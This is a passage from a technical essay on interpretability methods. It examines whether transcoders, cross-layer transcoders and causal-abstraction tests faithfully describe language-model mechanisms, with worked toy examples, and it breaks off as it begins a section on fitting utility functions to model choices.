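| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 20% to 30% unexplained; replacement score about 0.8 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Same top token on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Same top token on 86.4% to 90.8% of tokens |

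The agreement of over 97% comes from a narrow set of prompts, so it doesn't mean that replacement models have nearly caught up with their originals since 2025. Mao and colleagues used 50 fixed-format prompts for each of three memory tasks at each model size, and for one task the model only had to choose whether to add, update, delete or leave a memory. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, had deliberately left out easy predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still gives a figure of about 50% for complete replacement on varied text.

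Averages can also hide the layers that fit worst. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting training distribute the features across layers lowered the unexplained variance in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. For a researcher studying a step that happens there, the local figure matters more than the average of 27%.

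A replacement model with lower reconstruction error does not always match the original's outputs more closely. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacement models by keeping only the original's most active neurons in each layer and training a small linear correction. These models reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but came closer to the original's next-token probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on those probabilities. Still, some of what a transcoder reconstructs evidently has little effect on the model's final output.

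A replacement model can reproduce the original's overall output but get details wrong. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator without using error terms. In a visual comparison on ten prompts, the resulting images kept the composition and style of the originals and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Hu and colleagues' surrogate kept the reasoning model's attention and the earlier model's MLP layers. With those parts alone, it already agreed with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens, and adding the features raised this to about 90%. The features explain only what the extra training changed, so the rest of the computation is still as hard to interpret as before.

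Hu and colleagues also tested one of their findings on the original reasoning model. About 2.5% of the features were involved in producing hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the surrogate more than halved the length of its responses, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. When they suppressed the same features in the original, its responses also became shorter and its accuracy fell only slightly.

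## How a transcoder can match outputs by a different mechanism

Transcoders train only on the inputs and outputs of the original's MLP layers, so they can fit those layers well with features that have no counterpart in the original. This is hard to detect in a large language model, because nobody has an independent description of what its MLP layers do. Researchers have therefore tested transcoders on tiny models whose mechanisms they chose, and compared the features of larger transcoders with the original's neurons.

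### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used an original that computes absolute values. For each number xᵢ in a list, it returns

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The original treats each number separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. Each number in a training list was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned neurons almost identical to the original's.

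Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single list:

p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]

The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which contributed

p · ReLU(s p·x − t)

to the output. Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input x, and s and t are constants that make the feature active on p but not on most other lists. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original has nothing like it, since it handles p as it handles any other list.

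The datapoint feature appears because of the sparsity penalty. The transcoder needs three active features to reproduce the original's output on p if it copies the original's neurons, but only one if it uses the datapoint feature. The three ordinary features then have to stay inactive on p, or the output would be too large. In Olah's experiment, training had changed the directions of these three features so that they stayed inactive on p.

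In a small example of this failure, s = 1 and t = 2. The ordinary feature for the first number is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with similar features for the second and third.

| First three inputs | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |

If most numbers in the training lists are zero, lists like the third are rare and barely affect the average error. Olah found that datapoint features depended on the product of how often p appeared and how strongly training penalized active features.

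Language models train on many repeated texts and probably memorize some of them. A datapoint feature for a memorized text would be faithful to the original model, so finding a datapoint feature in a transcoder doesn't show whether the original memorized the text or only the transcoder did.

Errors on unusual inputs also occur in real models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds on how far sparse replacements in GPT-2 can depart from the original on inputs chosen to make them fail. The gap grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, which have the easier task of reconstructing a set of activations from a few features. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often a transcoder goes wrong on ordinary text.

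### Matching Jacobians

The last row of the table suggests a way to detect the problem. When x₁ rises by 0.1, only one of the original's outputs changes, but three of the transcoder's do. A Jacobian is a grid of such responses, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at p are

original: [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

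transcoder: [1 1 1; 1 1 1; 1 1 1]

with semicolons between the rows. Olah's proposed remedy adds the difference between them to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries. Six entries differ by 1 here, so the sum is 6.

A real layer's Jacobian can have millions of entries, so calculating all of them for every input would take a lot of compute. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v, which requires little compute, and takes the squared length of the difference between the results. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the squared length in this example is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6.

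With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers still pointed slightly in the wrong directions. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and identifies two problems. A transcoder could match the original's Jacobian more closely by using features that have large weights but are barely active, and so contribute little to the output. An exact match may also be undesirable, because superposition adds many small responses to the original's Jacobian that don't belong to the concept in use.

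Real transcoders don't match their originals' Jacobians well. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the match in the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work and found that it seemed to worsen as transcoders grew. One reason is that a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to input changes in at most 88 independent directions, while the original layer can respond in many more. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues got a closer match by replacing features with small linear transformations, each of which can respond in many directions.

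They also reconsidered the addition-table features, such as the one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They think these features describe the original's addition accurately in some sense, but miss a geometric structure that would let the original add with simpler transformations. The intervention that changed 1995 to 1998 is evidence that the original distinguishes these pairs of digits, but it doesn't establish that the original stores each pair as a separate entry.

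### Two steps replaced by a lookup table

A transcoder has to reproduce the original's state after every layer, and Olah notes that this limits how much its mechanism can differ from the original's. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to differ, because a feature in an early layer can contribute directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows that such a transcoder can match every state and still skip a step in the original's computation.

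They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where "a XOR b" means that exactly one of a and b is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if a and b match. g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The final output i is therefore 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

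Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the two layers' outputs perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second layer's features took their input from e, f, g and h, as the original's neuron does. The cross-layer version had eight working features in the first layer and never activated any in the second. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and contributed to both layers' outputs. The other four detected matching pairs and cancelled the corresponding values.

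One such feature could be

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Adding three similar features gives i directly from a, b, c and d. This is a lookup table, with one entry for each input that should return "true".

The cross-layer transcoder here matches the original's outputs and intermediate values perfectly, but its causal relations are wrong. On the input for which this feature is active, e, g and i are all 1. If a researcher changes e to 0 before the second layer of the original runs, i falls to 0. In the transcoder, i stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on e. Comparing Jacobians for the second layer would reveal the same error, because i depends on e only in the original.

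The lookup table can also fail off-distribution. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original returns 1, but the four lookup features add up to 0.

### Why extra decoders are cheap

The training loss encourages this shortcut. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the sparsity penalty for feature i is

λ tanh(c ‖Wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and Wᵢ joins the feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one vector. If a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 for each of n layers, the joined vector has length √n. The tanh function levels off at 1, so further decoder vectors add even less to the penalty.

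| Way of contributing, with c × aᵢ = 2 and λ = 1 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature, one layer | 0.96 |
| One feature, four layers | 1.00 |
| Four features, one layer each | 3.86 |

The first-layer features in the XOR example had to be active anyway to reproduce e, f, g and h. Using them to produce i as well added almost no penalty, while a second-layer feature would have added a separate one. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, extra decoders don't count toward that number.

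Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the sum of the decoders' separate lengths, which would make the penalty grow with n instead of √n, but they had not trained a transcoder this way. They also suggest limiting each feature to a few nearby layers.

### Shorter paths in language models

The ability to skip layers also made cross-layer transcoders attractive. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that paths from the prompt to the answer averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read and leave fewer places for a missing feature to interrupt the trace.

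Shorter paths also improve the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt. On another prompt, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 and the per-layer version 0.37, even though features and tokens accounted for nearly the same share of the inputs to each node (0.80 and 0.78). Path length could explain most of that difference, since raising those shares to the power of the path lengths gives similar scores: 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40. This is a rough check because it combines figures from two prompts. Skipping a step that the original takes would also shorten the paths and raise the score.

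Whether a shorter path is right depends on what the skipped layers do. If they only strengthen a "Copenhagen" signal, one feature can reasonably stand for all of them. But the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt also showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that if this interaction happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

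Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the shortcut in GPT-2. Their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. We would expect this pattern if the cross-layer transcoder took the shortcut, but also if its early features correctly replaced long chains of amplification.

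The larger cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B had a less extreme pattern. It could distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. But most of the middle layers received 12 to 14, so the transcoder hadn't moved most of the computation to the start.

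Lange and colleagues measured how much features in each layer contributed to Gemma 2 2B's most likely next token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily through the model. The two surrogates came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

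Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the widely used MIT software licence. Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with both types of transcoder and got incompatible explanations.

The per-layer graph contained two groups of features that together produced "sell". One promoted forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. If this graph is right, Gemma mostly uses its general knowledge of English, plus some memorized information about the licence. In the cross-layer graph, the features that promoted "sell" took their input mainly from features in the first two layers. Those early features identified particular tokens or were active on almost any text, which suggests that Gemma has memorized the whole phrase.

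The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer graph, so they tested those features further. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When they pushed the features in the negative direction at modest strength, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same change had a similar effect on an invented licence, whose wording Gemma could not have memorized.

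Lange and colleagues caution that either account could be right. If Gemma relies on a shallow lookup, the cross-layer transcoder is faithful and the per-layer transcoders' intermediate steps are artefacts. The change to "selling" seems to favour the per-layer account, because a complete lookup from the licence's words to "sell" should not depend much on a general representation of verb forms. However, the intervention may have pushed Gemma strongly towards "-ing" words instead of removing something it was using. The evidence is therefore stronger that Gemma has a verb-form direction than that it uses this direction to recall the licence.

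### Features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the original models' neurons. Like a transcoder feature, a neuron responds to a direction in its layer's input and adds a direction to the layer's output. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both nearly match the input and output directions of a single neuron. The threshold was usually a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. They counted each neuron as two units because neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations.

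In one set of transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the features two thirds of the way through the model, but 58% to 83% of activations. Their share of activations was much smaller in the early layers of most models.

To find out which features were reliable, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights (their "seed"). They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder. For transcoders that kept 64 features active in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, their counts imply these rates:

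| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Neuron features that recurred | Other features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

Many of the other features also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. A label for a feature that depends that much on the seed may describe an accident of training.

The pattern was different in transcoders that learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other recurring features represent. So neuron features aren't always the only stable ones.

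### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the original model's layer. The two small Jacobians in the absolute-value example have a similarity of 0.58. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features. By this measure, neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the original layer responds to small changes in its input.

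The test favours features that copy neurons, though. Suppose ten equally strong neurons together represent one concept, and their input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their output directions. Ten features that copied the neurons would match the layer's Jacobian perfectly. A single feature for the concept could reach a similarity of only 1/√10 (about 0.32), even if it described the concept correctly, so a low score doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. This example is an extreme case of the superposition problem that Olah raised. The test also covers only very small changes, while most interventions in circuit tracing are large.

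A distillation experiment in the same study avoids the need to choose between neurons and concepts. The teacher was an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, and the students were MLP layers of the same design. The student with as many neurons as the teacher left only 2.3% of the output variance unexplained, but it had close counterparts for only 73% of the teacher's neurons. A student with an eighth as many neurons left 15% of the variance unexplained and had close counterparts for only 0.9% of the teacher's neurons. A student can therefore reproduce most of a layer's output while matching almost none of its neurons.

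*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar test on a transformer designed so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest match was on average about 53% higher for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the autoencoder's average was at most about 0.66. The autoencoder therefore didn't fully recover the original's parts, even though they were already sparse.

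An experiment on addition gives some evidence about what transcoder features do in the original model. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that contributed to the same part of the layer's output, including 63 whose output directions closely matched those of neurons. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the original's output reduced its accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of training. But if these figures are comparable, removing all 87 reduced accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may still carry information that matters when the others are missing.

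Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that, in two cross-layer transcoders, the features that contributed most to later layers were the least like any neuron. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly summarized several layers of amplification might not resemble any single neuron either, so the result doesn't distinguish well between faithful and unfaithful connections.

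### How pruned neurons can replace a layer

If many useful features are copies of neurons, researchers might use the neurons themselves instead of a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025 by setting all weakly active neurons to zero. On every measure in their study, both types of transcoder clearly outperformed the remaining neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. When they kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the squared error was larger than the variance of the original's outputs, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. They then multiplied the pruned output y by a trained matrix:

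ŷ = W y

The matrix W at first leaves y unchanged. Training then adjusts it to reduce both the reconstruction error and the difference between the replacement model's next-token probabilities and the original's. Because W is the same for every token, it can't restore the particular neurons discarded for each one, but it can correct errors that are consistent across tokens. For example, if the discarded neurons usually supply a quarter of the output, in the same direction as the rest, multiplying by 4/3 restores the right size.

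This correction made the pruned neurons match the original's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did. Adding more trained terms reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve this match. The 2025 comparison tested neurons without any correction, so it underestimated how well they could replace a layer.

However, the correction makes the surrogate less like the original than the term "pruned neurons" suggests. In Gemma 3 4B, W has about 6.6 million numbers per layer and changes what every neuron contributes.

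Transcoder features were also much better than neurons at isolating specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they chose the unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated that unit most contained the pair. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the original model represents such pairs as separate units, so a clear label may describe something that only the surrogate has.

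### What each check can detect

These studies suggest several checks, but each would miss some errors. Retraining the transcoder with another seed exposes features that depend on the random starting weights. It probably wouldn't expose Olah's datapoint feature or the XOR lookup table, because the same data and loss would favor the same shortcut again. If a feature recurs across seeds, that is therefore better evidence that training reliably produces it than that the original model has it.

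| Check | Feature left over from random weights | Datapoint feature | One-step lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with another seed | Likely to expose it | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it |
| Compare per-layer and cross-layer transcoders | May expose it | Likely to miss it | Likely to show a conflict |
| Compare Jacobians | May expose it | Likely to expose it | Likely to expose it |
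| Break the link between layers in the original | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Likely to expose it |

Comparing surrogate types helps when their losses encourage different mistakes. A per-layer transcoder can't skip a layer and a cross-layer transcoder can, so a disagreement between the two shows where to look, as it did for the MIT licence. But both types penalize active features, so both could learn the same datapoint feature. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence about the original model than agreement between surrogates with unrelated biases.

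To test whether the original model uses two steps or one, researchers have to block what its later layer receives from the earlier one. The behaviour should largely survive if the later layer only amplifies a signal that is already there. If the later layer computes something new from the earlier layer's result, the behaviour should fail, as i does when e changes to 0. Disabling a whole layer or neuron is less informative because it can remove the amplification as well as the computation.

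Blocking the intermediate result was easy in the XOR network because Lange and colleagues had given each value its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result, usually with a transcoder. If the transcoder skips the intermediate step, it has no feature for that direction, so researchers need another surrogate, or the original's own neurons, to identify the direction to block.

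## When several mechanisms pass the same intervention test

To change an intermediate result inside a network, researchers need a rule for which activations carry that result. The theory of causal abstraction provides one, along with the most exact account so far of what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the network and the algorithm as two sets of variables linked by two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

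τ(Run(network with i)) = Run(algorithm with ω(i))

In other words, intervening on the network (the original) and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm (the surrogate). Usually, τ assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and ignores the rest.

### Transplanting one internal state

Suppose the input is two pairs of numbers, each number 0 or 1, and the task is to answer "yes" if the numbers match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. The obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

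A small network adapted from one in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, does the same task with four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

s = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)| − 0.99(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

It answers "yes" if s is zero or less. For τ, let B₁ be "match" when h₁ = h₂ and B₂ be "match" when h₃ = h₄.

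An interchange intervention runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, then copies part of the source's internal state into the base run. Here it copies h₁ and h₂:

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | s | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.98 | Yes | Yes |

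Both inputs give "no" by themselves, so the transplant can't simply have carried over the source's answer.

The test can also separate algorithms that always give the same answers. A rival algorithm could compare the first number with the third and the second with the fourth. It agrees with the original algorithm on all 16 inputs, because both answer "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But if h₁ and h₂ carried the rival's first comparison, the transplant should have changed nothing, because the first and third numbers differ in both the base and the source. To reject the rival altogether, a researcher would have to test every other place in the network that might carry its comparisons.

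Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, because the score compares only outputs, and the intermediate variables may still differ.

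### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits.

They searched in two ways. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else, then for logic gates that fitted each remaining neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy,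 including at least one for each algorithm.

The 159 alignments are the more troubling result, because the 45,543 circuit explanations only had to fit the outputs and activations. Some of the 159 may not conflict. If a network computes a value in one layer and passes it to the next, a transplant could succeed in either layer. Méloux and colleagues count two locations for one algorithm as incompatible explanations, which seems too strict in that case. Two different algorithms also passed, which is harder to explain away.

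As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a model that has to use its neurons for many tasks may be less ambiguous than these figures suggest. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

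Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, but there is indirect evidence that many circuits fit about equally well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes in data or settings led circuit-finding methods to very different circuits. Noisy estimates could also cause this, and they found plenty of noise.

### When the map does the computing

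Trained networks often spread a value over many neurons, so researchers let τ begin with a change of coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on a version of the pairs task. No groups of neurons in it matched the algorithm's variables, but directions in a rotated space did. Distributed alignment search, which found these directions, trains the rotation until interchange interventions give the same outputs in the network as in the algorithm. The match under intervention is therefore partly a result of fitting, as output fidelity is for an ordinary surrogate.

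With a more flexible map, this fitting can go badly wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a system that stores two values. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it differs, and D₂ is the final answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The system outputs D₂ and never uses D₁. A researcher could define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 ("match") if D₁ = D₂ and 0 ("differ") otherwise. These definitions give the correct values of B₁ and B₂ for every input.

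On the earlier base input, D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. On the source input, B₁ = 0. Copying that value into the base sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 0. Translated back, these values require D₁ to be 0 and D₂ to differ from it, so D₂ = 1 and the system answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Copying D₁ directly would have left the answer at "no", so the change to "yes" came from the comparison in the map.

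Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick is almost always available. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's state, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets these assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
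3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof covers interventions that use states the network can reach from real inputs, as researchers' interventions normally do. Roughly, if a state identifies its input, a sufficiently complex map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and return a state that produces the right output.

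Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on the Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. When the map was a neural network of up to eight layers, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in randomly initialized models, which can't do the task. These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. A perfect score with this map therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

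The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. In another experiment, on the pairs task, Sutter and colleagues tested an odd algorithm that stores only the first object. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map. They suspect that their map was too small.

### Restricting the map in advance

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps. Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if the rules for matching states are loose enough, physical systems count as running programs they plainly don't run. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation relative to a suitable class of maps.

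Restricting the test to linear maps restores some of its ability to rule out mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. The dilemma in the paper's title is that almost any mechanism passes when complex maps are allowed, but forbidding them risks missing what the network does.

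Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed. Their method of constructing a false mechanism works even in a layer that stores just two numbers. Let g be the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n control the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. Now define

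u = g + n,  v = g

This map is linear and reversible, since n = u − v. The "man" sentence has u = −2 and v = −1, and the "woman" sentence has u = 0. Copying u from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence gives n = 0 − (−1) = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to make verbs plural after feminine subjects, although g has no effect on the verb. The map combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

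They found this absurd gender rule in a real Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. No such variable had been found with rotations alone, but with the slightly more flexible map they found one that changed answers as predicted.

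Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions the map had found. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So those dimensions can change the tens digit, but Llama can add almost as well without them. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss, but the result is still strong evidence against a carry variable there. The feature swaps in Claude that produced "Sacramento" likewise don't show whether Claude needs those features to answer.

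### Predicting new inputs and new interventions

A map that merely memorizes should fail on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Success on new names would therefore have been much better evidence than success on the names used in training.

New inputs don't expose every false mechanism, though. The parasite features worked on held-out examples, and XOR has only four inputs apart from small random noise, so there is little new to test. Exposing the supposed carry variable required a different kind of intervention, which removed the dimensions instead of swapping their values.

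The choice of interventions also affects what a good score means. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the example of swapping each part of an internal state with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. Using 0.5 is a much harsher test, so a high score on it supports a stronger claim. An average score can also hide a pattern in the failures. An algorithm that scores 90% might describe the network perfectly on most inputs and not at all on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs among which every swap gives the predicted result, which could show a researcher where the explanation applies.

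Researchers can also estimate how easily a method finds a mechanism that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found "responses" in a dead fish, recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomized weights. With 20 such controls, a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or just under 0.05. This test would have exposed the eight-layer maps. But a trained network that uses another algorithm may be a more serious rival to the proposed mechanism than a random network.

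### Simplicity and multiple explanations

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. This helps them reject needlessly elaborate maps, but it doesn't help them choose between the two ways of pairing four numbers, because each uses three comparisons. Only the transplant distinguished them. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation of their XOR networks either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

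Another reply is that several explanations can be true at once, which is clearly right when they differ in their level of detail. In the four-neuron network, B₁ records only whether the first pair matches, while h₁ and h₂ also record which number is larger, and both descriptions are correct. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour and the level of detail before counting explanations, so differences in detail don't reconcile most of the explanations they found.

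Some of the explanations may describe backup routes. If either of two circuits can produce a behaviour alone, a researcher who finds one has found a real mechanism, but disabling only that circuit will not stop the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to separate the routes. If these fail, it advises researchers to report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

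Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. This view is reasonable for someone who only wants to change a model's answers, since even a parasite feature can do that. It is riskier for someone who will rely on the explanation in untested situations, where explanations that agreed on every test may make different predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits obtained through different defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

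## A utility function fitted to a language model's choices

Several goals can fit the same behaviour, just as several algorithms can. Claims about goals have a further problem, because "the system has goal G" can mean at least three things:

1. G predicts the system's choices well.
2. An internal state represents G and steers the system's choices.
3. Training rewarded G.

To support the first claim, researchers need to predict choices they did not use to infer G, preferably in different kinds of situations. To support the second, they need to show that changing the internal state changes the system's choices in the way a change of goal would. The third claim is about the system's history, so researchers can settle it from the training records without observing the finished system.

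What training rewarded, what predicts a system's behaviour and what its internal state represents can differ. Suppose the cleaning robot learned to steer towards the warmest corner because its engineers rewarded it for reaching the dock there. "Reach the dock" describes what training rewarded and predicts where the robot goes every evening, but the internal state that steers it represents warmth.

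### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted the kind of surrogate the first claim requires, a utility function. It gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers more.

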